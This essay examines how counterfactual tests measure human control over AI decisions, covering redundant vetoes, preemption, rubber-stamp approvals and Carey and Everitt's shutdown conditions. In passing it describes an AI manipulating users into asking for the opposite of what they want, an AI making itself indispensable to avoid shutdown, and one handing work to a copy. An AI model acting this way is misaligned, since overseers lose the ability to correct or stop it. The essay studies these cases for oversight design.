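# Overdetermination and redundant human vetoes in measuring human control over AI outcomes

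## How control is measured by asking what would have changed

In many decisions, an AI system now proposes and a person approves, or a person acts and software corrects. Human control is the extent to which the people, rather than the software, determine the result. The most common way to measure it is counterfactual, by supposing that one participant had chosen differently and checking whether the result would have changed. Lawyers have long used this method as the but-for test (but for the defendant's act, would the harm have occurred?), and they have long known that it fails when two people each do enough to cause a harm. The harm would still have occurred if either one alone had refrained, so neither act counts as a cause under the test. This is overdetermination, in which two or more choices operate together and each is enough to produce the outcome. It is common where people and machines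 check the same work, because engineers add second checks on purpose.

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, is about to delete a company's old customer records. A human reviewer sees every proposed deletion and can refuse it. An automated monitor scans the same proposals and can block them. This time both reject the deletion, and the records stay. If either had let the deletion through, the other would still have stopped it. The usual test of control asks whether the outcome would have changed if one of them had acted differently. By that test neither had any control over the outcome, although the company uses both to prevent such deletions and both worked as intended.

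### Two vetoes, four cases

It helps to write the case down as a structural model: a set of variables, with equations for how they fix one another, from which one can compute what would have happened. Two yes/no variables are enough here. Let $H = 1$ if the human vetoes and 0 if not, and let $M = 1$ if the monitor vetoes and 0 if not. A veto is a choice that is enough by itself to stop an action, so the outcome $S$ (1 if the action stops, 0 if it goes ahead) follows the equation

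$$S = \max(H, M).$$

Unlike a log of past actions, the equation also covers values that did not occur. We can find out what would have happened without the human's veto by setting $H$ to 0 and recomputing $S$ with the same equation.

An outcome has but-for dependence on a choice if changing only that choice, and letting the rest of the model respond, would change the outcome. An agent is pivotal if the outcome depends in this way on that agent's choice. Letting the rest of the model respond matters when one agent reacts to the other, as in preemption, where one choice brings about the outcome and so prevents a second, equally sufficient choice from doing so. In the deletion case, the reviewer and the monitor decide independently, so changing one choice does not change the other, and there are four possible cases.

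| Human | Monitor | Action | Is the human pivotal? | Is the monitor pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| veto | veto | stops | no | no |
| veto | no veto | stops | yes | no |
| no veto | veto | stops | no | yes |
| no veto | no veto | goes ahead | yes | yes |

Suppose two people can each veto an AI's action, and a person's control is measured by whether changing their decision alone would have changed the outcome. Each person then gets full credit for an action that neither vetoes, since either could have stopped it, but no credit for stopping an action that both veto, since the other's veto would have been enough.

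There is a further oddity in the table. The human is pivotal when $\max(0, M)$ differs from $\max(1, M)$, which is to say when $M = 0$. The human's own choice has dropped out of the condition. One could compute the reviewer's score over a whole year from the monitor's log, without looking at a single thing the reviewer did. (This is also why an approver who never refuses anything can get a high score.)

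An invented example shows how badly this measure can behave. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions. Both checks veto 40 of them, the human alone vetoes 10, the monitor alone vetoes another 10, and 940 go ahead. The human is pivotal for 10 of the 60 stops, about 17%, and for all 940 actions that went ahead. Now the company improves the monitor so that it also catches the 10 actions that only the human had vetoed. The human still vetoes the same 50 actions and the same 60 are stopped, but the human is no longer pivotal for any of the stops. Measured human control over what the company prevents falls from 17% to zero only because the monitor now agrees with the human more often.

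The entries also don't behave like shares of a whole, because their total varies. Neither agent is pivotal when both veto, one is when only one vetoes, and both are when neither does. Dividing each agent's score by the total would make the scores sum to one when at least one agent is pivotal, but this is impossible when both veto because the total is zero.

The same is true of outcomes other than a stop. When one agent's choice is enough to produce an outcome and both agents make that choice, neither gets credit for it. For example, if either of two agents can raise an alarm, neither is pivotal for the alarm when both raise it, but each is pivotal for the silence when both stay silent.

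Still, the zero is correct if control means being able to change the result. Even if the reviewer had wanted the deletion to go ahead, the monitor would have blocked it. But the zero does not mean that there was no effective human check.

### The same zero in a published metric

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, ran into this problem with a metric meant for cars, robots and pedestrians. Their idea is that one agent is causally responsible for another's path to the extent that it takes away the other's options. For an agent $j$ they compute $V_j$, the volume of accelerations that $j$ could choose over a short time window without a collision. They do this once with what another agent $i$ actually did, and once with what people would normally expect $i$ to do in that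 situation, which they call the *move de rigueur*. In their simplest examples the expected move is to keep the same speed and direction. The score, which they name FeAR after the paper's title, is the proportion of options lost:

$$\text{FeAR}_{i,j} = \frac{V_j(\text{expected move of } i) - V_j(\text{actual move of } i)}{V_j(\text{expected move of } i) + \epsilon}$$

The small positive number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and George and colleagues limit the result to between −1 and 1. In their opening example, a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of the pedestrian's safe options, so the robot scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down and gives the robot about 10% more safe options, so the pedestrian scores −0.1.

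They then put an agent at rest between two others, which both accelerate towards it from a standstill. The agent in the middle has no safe move left, so its $V$ is 0. If either attacker had stayed put, as expected, the other would still have hit the middle agent, and $V$ would still have been 0. The numerator is therefore 0 minus 0, and each attacker scores zero even though together they removed all of the middle agent's safe moves.

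FeAR refines the but-for test in three ways. It gives a graded score instead of a yes-or-no answer, compares an action with a norm instead of with its absence, and measures options instead of a single outcome. These refinements do not solve the problem of overdetermination, because the calculation still changes one agent's behaviour at a time. They even make the failure more abrupt. George and colleagues note that a given restriction counts for more when other agents or obstacles have already narrowed the victim's options, since the denominator is then smaller. It follows from the formula that if one attacker leaves the victim very few safe moves and a second attacker removes those, the second scores close to 1. If the first attacker removes them as well, the second's score drops to 0, although it is driving exactly as before.

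George and colleagues acknowledge that their metric is for individuals and recommend measures of group responsibility for overdetermined cases. They also point to a partial remedy within FeAR. For each agent, they compute how much room for action remains compared with a situation in which all the others had made their expected moves. This value is 0 for the agent in the middle, so the metric does show that the others together left it no choice.

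Treating the reviewer and the monitor as a group, as the advice suggests, only partly helps to measure the human share of control. The group is pivotal, because the deletion would go ahead if both withdrew their vetoes at once. This accounts for the control they have together but gives no rule for dividing it between the person and the machine. Some proposals divide it by counting how many other choices would have to change before an agent becomes pivotal (the degree of responsibility). Others score every possible coalition before anyone has acted.

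Control in this sense is separate from moral blame. George and colleagues treat causal influence as a precondition of blame, praise and liability, which also depend on what the agent knew and why it acted. A reviewer who blocks a harmless action out of spite controls the outcome as much as one who blocks a dangerous action after careful thought.

### Why a human share is wanted now

The human share is the portion of control over an outcome, or a class of outcomes, that a measure assigns to humans rather than AI systems. Much of the demand for such a number comes from a worry that humans will slowly lose influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden seizure of power by AI, because AI becomes the more competitive choice in one role after another. The paper calls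 for work "to estimate the degree of disempowerment", among other research. Ordinary statistics might not reveal this loss, because in the milder version of the scenario the economy grows and people keep considerable purchasing power while their part in economic decisions shrinks.

Kulveit and colleagues rely on an idea very close to pivotality. They argue that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they could not run without human labour and thought. Strikes, for example, give workers leverage because they stop production. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose this leverage once AI alternatives are available, even if AI has not yet replaced anyone. People may still do the same work as before, but output would no longer depend on them.

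This case has the same formal structure as the two-veto case, since production continues if either the workers or the machines keep it going. Here, though, a measure of control should give zero, because striking workers need the power to prevent an outcome and a substitute removes it. The reviewer wanted to secure an outcome, which a second check does not make harder. A measure based only on pivotality gives zero in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a loss of leverage from the addition of a backup.

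Two percentages in circulation look like human shares, or their complements. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its AI model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes the estimate, proposes numbers that would let outsiders follow how far AI is building its own successors. "Led" means that people may give high-level instructions, the AI does most of the work, and people supervise, as 杨 explained in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least the next level down, at which the AI "collaborates", and none had reached full autonomy.

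This figure describes who does the work, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the human. Suppose two laboratories both report 26%, and in both the supervisors reject a third of what the AI produces. In the first, nothing else would have caught those errors, but in the second, automated tests would have rejected every item anyway. By the but-for test, the supervisors' rejections count fully in the first laboratory and not at all in the second. It would also be wrong to treat the remaining 74% as the human share, because much of it is joint work and the people supervising the other 26% may be able to stop any of that 26%.

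The second percentage comes from Google DeepMind, which reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, finds more generally that parts of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved".

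A count of the changes in which a person took part doesn't show that the person was "needed" in the but-for sense, though this figure comes closer to showing that than Anthropic's does. To show it, one would have to know what the system would have produced if left alone, and whether a colleague or a second AI system would have made the same correction. The other 12% is just as ambiguous, because if an engineer could have rejected those changes and did not, the engineer was pivotal for every one of them, by the same reasoning as when neither the reviewer nor the monitor vetoes. The true but-for figure could therefore be higher or lower than 88%. The two companies' figures also can't be compared with each other, since one counts research work and the other counts code changes.

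A third assessment does ask a what-if question, but about the AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Globaia's summary, METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. The uncertainty is large, and METR would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Outsiders also have limited means of checking these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

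Even if the 80% figure is exactly right, the humans' share can't be found by subtracting it from 100. The speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, and the AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Most of the gain would disappear without the AI, and presumably most of it would also disappear without the researchers. When both are necessary, each can be responsible for nearly all of the gain in the but-for sense.

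The opening case has a real counterpart in the same set of Anthropic figures. 杨 reported that in August automated monitors blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions by the company's AI agents, or roughly one in 47,000. That is more than 20,000 blocked decisions in a month. The blocking rate would be the same whether a person would have stopped all of them or none of them had the monitor let them through. Finding out how many a person would have stopped would take an experiment, such as giving human reviewers a sample of the blocked decisions without the monitor's verdict and recording which ones they would have refused.

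## Simultaneous causes, preemption, override and standby backups

The reviewer and the monitor both acted, but a second check can also stay in reserve, act too late, or be overridden by a higher-ranking command. In *Causation as Influence* (2000), the philosopher David Lewis gives a definition of redundant causation that covers all of these cases. Causation is redundant when two separate potential causes of an effect are both present and either one alone would have been followed by the effect, so the effect depends on neither. In symmetrical cases, the two have an equal claim to be called causes. In asymmetrical cases, one caused the effect and the other was only a backup. Lewis reserves "overdetermination" for the symmetrical cases, though other writers use it for every kind of redundancy.

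The but-for test cannot separate the symmetrical cases from the asymmetrical ones, because the answer is "no" in every case. Yet a driver who brakes while the emergency system is on standby has stopped the car, whereas a driver whose brake signal arrived too late has not.

### Four ways to stop a car

Suppose a car is heading for a stationary lorry. The driver can brake, and so can an automatic emergency braking system, software that applies the brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision. Either can stop the car alone. Let $D = 1$ if the driver brakes, $A = 1$ if the system brakes, and $S = 1$ if the car stops in time.

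In overdetermination, both brake at the same moment and both forces act on the wheels. The equation is the one for two vetoes:

$$S = \max(D, A).$$

As with two vetoes, neither agent is pivotal.

A standby backup acts only if the first agent does not. Let $R = 1$ if the system is on and has detected the lorry. Then

$$A = \min(R, 1 - D), \qquad S = \max(D, A).$$

The driver brakes, so $A = 0$ and the system never fires. This is early preemption: the driver's act cuts off the system's process before it gets going. If the driver had not braked, $A$ would have become 1 and the car would have stopped anyway, so the driver is not pivotal. Nor is the system, since the driver would have stopped the car with the system off. The driver would look pivotal if $A$ stayed at its actual value of 0, and several formal scores of responsibility do hold it there. The but-for test lets the system respond. (The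 Frankfurt cases in the debate about free will have a similar structure, with a silent backup that guarantees what a person chooses to do.)

In late preemption, both send a signal and the driver's arrives first. Let $D$ and $A$ now stand for the signals sent, and let $B_D$ and $B_A$ record which signal actually applies the brakes:

$$B_D = D, \qquad B_A = \min(A, 1 - B_D), \qquad S = \max(B_D, B_A).$$

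The driver's signal has already applied the brakes when the system's signal arrives. Without the driver's signal, the system's would have applied them a moment later, so again neither signal passes the but-for test. In Lewis's similar example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits it first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was.

The border between early and late preemption can depend on an engineering detail. Suppose the driver presses the pedal but the brake line leaks. If the system stands down whenever the pedal moves, the car hits the lorry, but if it stands down only when the driver's brakes are working, it steps in. With the first design, the driver's stop depends on pressure in the brake line, which depends on the pedal, so the stop can be traced back to the driver step by step. Lewis's 1973 theory defined causation as a chain of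 this kind. With the second design the chain breaks, because the system would make up for lost pressure. Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, point out that this is why the theory handles early preemption but fails on late preemption. Used as a measure of human control, the theory would, oddly, credit the driver only when the backup is the worse of the two.

### Override, and whether it is a separate kind

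In an override, both agents issue a command and a priority rule makes only one of them operative. If each can only brake or do nothing, the equation is $\max(D, A)$ once more, and the model looks exactly like overdetermination. The priority rule appears only when the commands can conflict. Suppose the driver can also accelerate, and the driver's command takes priority:

$$S = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the driver brakes} \\ 0 & \text{if the driver accelerates} \\ A & \text{if the driver does nothing.} \end{cases}$$

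Suppose the driver and the system both command the brakes. The car stops on the driver's command, but it would also have stopped if either one had done nothing. Neither is pivotal when the alternative is doing nothing, as in the other three cases. If the alternative is accelerating, the driver is pivotal and the system is not, because the driver's command takes priority. The but-for test needs a stated alternative, and for an agent with priority, the choice of alternative determines the result. If the two always agreed for a year, the records from that year would not show the driver's authority.

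Jonathan Schaffer introduced this structure in *Trumping Preemption* (2000) and called it trumping. In his example, a law of magic says that the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog, and Morgana casts the same spell at six. At midnight, Merlin's spell turns the prince into a frog, although nothing interrupted Morgana's. Lewis gives a simpler example, which he credits to Bas van Fraassen. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They know they must obey the senior officer if orders conflict, so they advance because of the major's order.

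Not everyone accepts that trumping is a separate kind of redundancy. Bernstein (2014), in *A Closer Look at Trumping*, asks when the mechanism selects between the causes. Her example is a safe that locks at midnight in response to the first command of the day. If the first command disables the second on arrival, the case is early preemption. If both commands stay active until midnight and the safe then checks their times, both processes run through to the effect. She calls this an asymmetric form of overdetermination, in which the losing command is still a cause of sorts. Hitchcock (2011), in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, also sees little reason to treat trumping as preemption.

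Bernstein's question is useful, and an engineer can usually answer it from the design. But whatever the answer, the priority rule matters for human control because it determines whether the person's or the machine's decision takes effect when the two conflict.

A fatal crash in the Florida Keys illustrates such a rule. A Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance software ran through a T-intersection at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. According to Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025), the driver was looking for his dropped phone while pressing the accelerator. Pressing it would have triggered a message that the cruise control would not brake. Because the driver had priority over the software, his use of the accelerator was decisive, but he was not watching the road and so was not exercising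 the considered judgement that people usually hope an override will protect.

### Describing the result more finely

One might try to rescue the but-for test by applying it to this particular stop, at this time and place. With a standby backup, the system would have braked later than the driver did, so the car would have stopped closer to the lorry. In late preemption the difference might be a few hundredths of a second. Lewis describes a version by the philosopher L. A. Paul, in which something counts as a cause if, without it, the effect would have happened later or not at all. Lewis extends this to any difference in when or how the effect occurs.

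This gives the driver credit in both cases of preemption. It doesn't help when two identical commands arrive together and a rule selects one, since removing either leaves the stop exactly as it was. It also counts too many things as causes. Lewis's example is a poisoned man whose dinner slows the poison, so that the exact time of his death depends on the dinner. In the car, the weight of the luggage would similarly affect the exact stopping point. Lewis replies that the real cause usually makes a much larger difference than irrelevant factors do.

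The finer test may be good enough for causation, but it measures the wrong thing for control. If the driver's braking left two extra metres in front of the lorry, the driver gets credit under this test for those metres, but the question was who prevented the crash.

### Preemption requires proof

So far the sorting has relied on a judgement about whose process produced the outcome. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) defines overdetermining and preempted causes for any theory of causation, meaning any rule that takes a structural model and an outcome and returns a list of causes. An overdetermining cause is on the theory's list but fails the but-for test. A putative cause would pass the but-for test if some of the listed causes had taken other values, possibly with some of the remaining variables held at their actual values. A preempted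 cause is a putative cause that is not on the list.

These definitions are broader than the usual ones. If the driver is a cause in the standby case under a given theory, the driver is an "overdetermining" cause in Dyrkolbotn's sense, even though the system never braked. The labels also depend on the theory. If both the driver and the waiting system were causes under a theory, there would be no preemption.

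Dyrkolbotn limits this freedom by adding a principle of presumption. A putative cause counts as a cause unless a variable that is not itself a cause shows that something blocked it. The late-preemption model contains such a variable, $B_A$, and $B_A = 0$ means that the system's signal never applied the brakes. The model of simultaneous braking has no such variable, so both agents count as causes.

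The same rule could apply to the deletion that the reviewer and the monitor both rejected. If the record shows only two refusals, both count as having contributed. To claim that the monitor preempted the reviewer, the company would need evidence of a block, such as a record that the system had already cancelled the proposal when the reviewer refused it. This seems a sensible default, but a company with poor logs will credit its reviewers more generously than one with good logs.

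In Dyrkolbotn's main test case, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. In the car version, the driver brakes half as hard as necessary and the system brakes fully. The driver is not pivotal, but the system is if its alternative was to do nothing. A definition of causation that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern published in 2015 does not include Jane among the causes of Bob's death. It does include her if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, or if Julie is replaced by two people who each give 99% of a dose. Jane's status therefore depends on what Julie could have done or on how many other people gave Bob poison, even though Jane does the same thing each time.

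Dyrkolbotn would count Jane as a contributor in all three versions, because nothing shows that Julie's poison blocked hers. He would count her even if she gave 1% of a dose. His account therefore counts a light touch on the brake as a contribution, but it doesn't measure how much credit the touch deserves, which is also needed to calculate a human share.

### Choosing the route

In a switch, a person chooses between two routes that lead to the same result. Suppose a recruiter decides which of two AI models will screen a job applicant, and both would reject the applicant. Let $F = 1$ if the recruiter picks the first model and 0 if the second, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be 1 if the respective model would reject. The applicant's rejection is

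$$E = \max\big(\min(F, X_1),\ \min(1 - F, X_2)\big).$$

When $X_1 = X_2 = 1$, the applicant fails whichever model the recruiter picks. The equivalent example in philosophy is a railway switch that sends a train down one of two tracks that rejoin before the station.

Andreas and Günther hold that flipping the switch does not cause the train's arrival. They rely on the philosopher Carolina Sartorio's principle that if an event causes an effect, its absence would not have caused the same effect. The recruiter's choice fails this test because picking the other model would also have brought about the rejection.

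Dyrkolbotn leans the other way. He points out that a fallen tree might have blocked the unused track, and then the switch would clearly have mattered. He also doubts the principle. Suppose Jane and Julie each give Bob half a lethal dose, one using poison A and the other poison B. A person who must choose between giving A and giving B helps to kill Bob either way, so it seems wrong that the alternative cancels that person's role.

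The fallen tree example is more helpful for thinking about human control. Choosing a model gives the recruiter control over the result to the extent that the models might have disagreed. If they disagree about one applicant in five, the choice matters for that fifth, provided the recruiter has some idea what each model would decide. If they never disagree, the recruiter controls which software runs but not who gets the job. A company could let its staff choose among a dozen models that always agree without giving them any say over the outcome.

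But a standby backup can have the same equations as a switch. If the standby model includes the condition $H$ that the driver's brake line is intact, the car stops when the driver brakes and $H = 1$, or when the driver does not brake and $R = 1$. Replacing the driver's choice with $F$, $H$ with $X_1$ and $R$ with $X_2$ gives the recruiter's equation. The test that excludes the recruiter would therefore also exclude the driver, even though the driver's foot stopped the car. Andreas and Günther acknowledge the general problem that models with the same structure can require different verdicts.

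A measure based only on the structural model must treat the driver and the recruiter alike. There is a real difference between them, since the driver does the braking while the recruiter does no screening, but capturing it requires information from outside the equations.

### Two failures to stop

Redundancy can also affect things that nobody does. Suppose an AI agent is about to do damage, the overseer does not press the stop button, and nobody had connected the button. Let $P = 1$ if the overseer presses and $C = 1$ if the button works. Stopping the agent takes both, so the harm $Y$ follows

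$$Y = 1 - \min(P, C) = \max(1 - P,\ 1 - C).$$

This is the two-veto equation with omissions in place of vetoes. Either omission is enough for the harm to occur. With $P = C = 0$, neither pressing alone nor connecting the wire alone would have prevented the harm, so the but-for test counts neither omission as a cause.

Lawyers discuss this problem through a car-hire case, the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928). Adams, an injured pedestrian or bystander, sued the hire company over the car's brakes. The evidence about their condition was in "irreconcilable conflict", and other evidence suggested that the driver had sped across a crowded crossing without trying to brake. The court held that a hire company owes other road users a duty to inspect its cars, but it reversed the judgment because the trial judge had refused two jury instructions to which the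 company was entitled on its version of the facts. The court never found both that the brakes were defective and that the driver had not tried to use them. In the textbook version, both failures occurred, and the court let the company off because the accident would have happened anyway.

In *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, the legal scholar Richard Wright (2025) acknowledges that he and others had misdescribed the case, but he still finds the hypothetical version useful. He argues that braking is a process that needs several conditions, and that the first omission to make its failure irretrievable is the cause, since nobody can cause the failure of a process that has already failed. If the brakes were defective, the defect caused the injury, not the driver's failure to brake. By the same reasoning, the missing wire caused the AI agent's damage, not the overseer's inaction.

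In 2007 Wright had argued the opposite, that the failure to press the brakes preempted the failure to repair them. The case for blaming the driver is that a brake defect has no effect until someone tries to use the brakes, and nobody did. One could say the same of a disconnected button that nobody pressed. But this only explains why the defect stayed hidden, and doesn't show that the brakes would have worked.

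Wright's newer argument also has a weak point in the word "irretrievably". A technician could have reconnected the button up to the last moment, just as the overseer could have decided to press it. If both chances ended at the same time, neither omission became irretrievable before the other. The hired car is an easier case because the company presumably could not have repaired the brakes once the driver was speeding towards the crossing.

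That leaves a case for blaming both. Each omission guaranteed the harm, and under Dyrkolbotn's presumption both count unless something shows that one blocked the other. If neither is blamed, each party can use the other's failure as an excuse. Lewis mentions a way to soften this by saying that the combination caused the harm although neither part did. Schaffer describes the dispute over whether each part is a cause as one between individualism and collectivism.

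Control is easier to determine here than blame. The overseer had no control over the agent, because nothing the overseer chose could have stopped it. This is true even of an overseer who would have pressed the button immediately. Whoever left the button unconnected took that control away. If both were people, they could have prevented the harm together, so the failure was entirely human even though each of them individually scores zero.

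Wright contrasts the hired car with the Florida crash, where he argues that neither Tesla's failures nor the driver's had already made the other's irrelevant. The car would have stopped in time if the driver had paid attention and braked, or if Tesla had built it to brake regardless of the accelerator, so both parties' failures were but-for causes. The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla, and ordered the company to pay $243 million (Condon and Fischer, 2025, *Jury's order for Tesla to pay $243 million in Autopilot crash*). These percentages would be a poor estimate of the human share of control, because they divide fault and can add up to 100 even though either party alone could have prevented the crash.

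The kinds of redundancy differ in which process reached the result, and each needs different evidence.

| Kind | Example | Whose process reached the result? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | Driver and system brake together | Both | Both forces acted at once |
| Early preemption by a standby backup | Driver brakes, system never fires | The driver's | The system was ready but sent no signal |
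| Late preemption | Both send signals, the driver's arrives first | The driver's | Arrival times at the brakes |
| Override | Both command, a rule selects the driver | Possibly both, but only the driver's command was operative | The priority rule, tested with conflicting commands |
| Switch | Recruiter picks one of two models that would both reject | The chosen model's | What the other model would have decided |
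| Double omission | Overseer does not press an unconnected button | No stopping process ran | Whether the button worked, and until when someone could have fixed it |

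## When a human approval is a rubber stamp

The but-for test can also give a person too much credit. Suppose the company with the old customer records changes its procedure, so that the agent can delete nothing until a manager signs. Let $P = 1$ if the agent proposes a deletion and $A = 1$ if the manager signs. The deletion goes ahead ($Y = 1$) only if both happen:

$$Y = \min(P, A).$$

Whenever $P = 1$, changing $A$ changes $Y$, so the manager is pivotal for every deletion the agent proposes. This is true whether the manager studies each file for an hour or signs a stack of forms during a phone call.

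The signature during the phone call is probably a rubber stamp, meaning a required approval from someone who would approve practically every case that arises. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe automated systems that include a person only to check a box, and call the result a "veneer of human oversight". The but-for test misses this problem because it measures only what would happen if the person refused, not whether they ever would.

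### Three questions about an approval

A refusal may not stop the action, because the agent might send the same request again in different words, use a tool that needs no signature, or ask another manager. If either of two managers can approve and one of them signs everything, the other's refusal never changes the outcome. An engineer can check whether a refusal stops the action by entering one and watching what the system does, without knowing anything about the managers' habits.

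A human approval is a rubber stamp if there is no realistic case in which the approver would refuse. Whether such a case exists depends on how much time and information the approver has, and on the consequences they would face for refusing. An approver who would refuse only a request entitled "destroy the company's accounts" is still a rubber stamp, because that request is unrealistic and almost anyone would refuse it.

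A human veto is redundant if something else would have stopped the action anyway. Even if a manager is diligent and every refusal is final, a later monitor might have blocked the same deletions.

### A thousand requests

In an invented example, a reviewer sees 1,000 requests from an AI agent, refuses 30 and approves 970. Refusals are final, and there is no other check. If we reverse the reviewer's decisions one at a time, the outcome changes every time, so the reviewer is pivotal in all 1,000 cases. If we instead replace the reviewer with an automatic "yes", only the outcomes of the 30 refused requests change.

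If an automated check would have blocked 24 of the 30 requests the reviewer rejected and none of the other 970, replacing the reviewer with a constant "yes" changes only 6 outcomes. Let $A_i = 1$ if the reviewer approves request $i$ and $M_i = 1$ if the check would block it. The request goes ahead when $A_i(1 - M_i) = 1$. The number of outcomes that depend on the reviewer's decision is $\sum_i (1 - M_i)$, and the number that a constant "yes" would change is $\sum_i (1 - A_i)(1 - M_i)$.

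| Change to the reviewer | Outcomes that change without the check | Outcomes that change with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse each decision, one at a time | 1,000 | 976 |
| Replace the reviewer with a constant "yes" | 30 | 6 |

The 1,000 measures the power that comes with the job, whoever holds it. The 30 measures this reviewer's effect, and the 6 measures that effect given the backup. A company needs the first figure to know whether someone could halt the agent in an emergency. To decide whether the reviewer's work adds anything to the software, it should look at the 6 and at how much harm those 6 requests would have done.

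Replacing the person with a constant "yes" changes 30 of the 1,000 decisions, while a constant "no" would change the other 970. The right replacement depends on what would happen if the person left. Companies that remove a human approval step usually want the agent to carry on, so "yes" is the natural comparison for a safety check. If the person's approval starts something that would otherwise never happen, such as a grant, "no" may be more natural.

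Even then, the figure of 30 measures the reviewer's effect, not their judgement, since a machine that refused 3% of requests at random would also score about 30. The figure can also understate the reviewer's effect, because it holds the requests fixed. If the people who write the agent's instructions know that the reviewer turns down risky deletions, they may stop asking for them. If a constant "yes" replaced the reviewer for a year, the next 1,000 requests might be worse.

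### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives formal conditions for a closely related case, in which a person can tell an AI system to shut down. The goal is to define a variant of corrigibility. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction from its overseers without improperly influencing them. In the model, the AI acts, the human gives an instruction $H$, and the AI acts again. $H = 0$ is a request to shut down, $S = 0$ means the AI has shut down, and $U$ is how good the result is for the human.

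Obedience is the condition

$$P(S = 0 \mid \operatorname{do}(H = 0)) = 1.$$

The $\operatorname{do}$ means that we set the instruction to "shut down" ourselves, whatever the human would have said, and then see what happens. This tests whether a refusal stops the action. It also covers other routes to the action, because $S = 0$ requires any subagents to have shut down too, so an AI that stops after handing its work to a copy is not obedient.

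Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, in which the AI never ignores a shutdown request that the human actually makes. If the human never makes one, the AI meets this definition automatically, even if the shutdown button isn't connected. So a year of approvals from someone who never refuses is no evidence that a refusal would work.

Vigilance is about the person. Let $pa^H$ be the information the human has when giving the instruction, and $U_{S=0}$ the value of the result if the AI were shut down. The human is vigilant if

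$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid pa^H] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H] \ \Rightarrow\ H = 0,$$

which is to say that the human requests shutdown whenever shutdown would be better in expectation. This answers the question of whether the person would refuse, and sets a higher standard than one realistic refusal, since a single lapse breaks it. It does not penalise excessive refusals. Someone who always requests shutdown is vigilant.

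An AI could exploit a loophole by making itself indispensable. If it alone can run a company's payroll, even a vigilant manager may have no reason to switch it off. Carey and Everitt close this loophole with a condition they call caution, $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$, where zero is a neutral result for the human. Caution affects whether refusal is a realistic option, though it doesn't settle any of the three questions by itself.

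Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the human does not lose out on average. If the human's information favours shutdown, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient AI complies. Otherwise, letting the AI continue is at least as good as stopping it. The expected result is therefore no worse than shutdown, and a cautious AI ensures that shutdown is no worse than neutral. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), says the AI must be obedient and cautious "while the overseer is vigilant". The 2023 definition requires the AI to ensure that vigilance, so an AI that distracts its overseer does not meet the definition even if it obeys every instruction.

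None of the conditions directly concerns whether something else would have stopped the action. But a backup can affect what vigilance requires, because the expected result of letting the AI proceed depends on what would happen next. Suppose all 30 refusals in the invented example were justified. If the reviewer knew which 24 requests the automated check would block, a vigilant reviewer could approve those and refuse only the other 6. If the reviewer couldn't tell them apart, each of the 30 would have a one in five chance of getting through if approved, and vigilance would require refusing them all (assuming a blocked request does no harm and a successful one does). The backup doesn't affect obedience, which requires only that a refusal be enough to stop the action, even if something else would also have stopped it.

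Carey and Everitt's running example shows a separate weakness in the but-for test. Half the users of a chatbot want to keep talking and half do not. Continuing the conversation is worth 1 for a user who wants to and −1 for one who doesn't, and stopping is worth 0. Users ask for what they want unless they are manipulated. One chatbot doesn't manipulate users and does what they ask. Another manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. Both chatbots stop only for the users who want to stop, so both have an average value of 1/2.

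The user is pivotal in both cases, because a different request would have produced a different outcome. But asking the manipulative chatbot to stop makes it continue. Obedience rules this out because it specifies which way the outcome must change. Carey and Everitt say the manipulative chatbot has "shutdown alignment", meaning it shuts down when it should, by whatever means. If users came to care only about having their instructions followed, the chatbot's average value would fall to −1.

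Vigilance also has a weakness, because it depends on the information the person has. Suppose 97% of an agent's requests are each worth 1, the other 3% each do 10 units of damage, and the reviewer sees the same one-line summary for all of them. The average request is then worth $0.97 - 0.30 = 0.67$, which is better than stopping, so a reviewer who rubber-stamps every request is still vigilant. Keeping the dangerous requests rare and the summaries vague is enough to keep such a reviewer vigilant.

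### How courts recognise a formality

European judges have had to distinguish real human decisions from formal ones under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. If a formal sign-off counted as a human decision, a company could avoid the rule by paying someone to sign whatever the software recommends.

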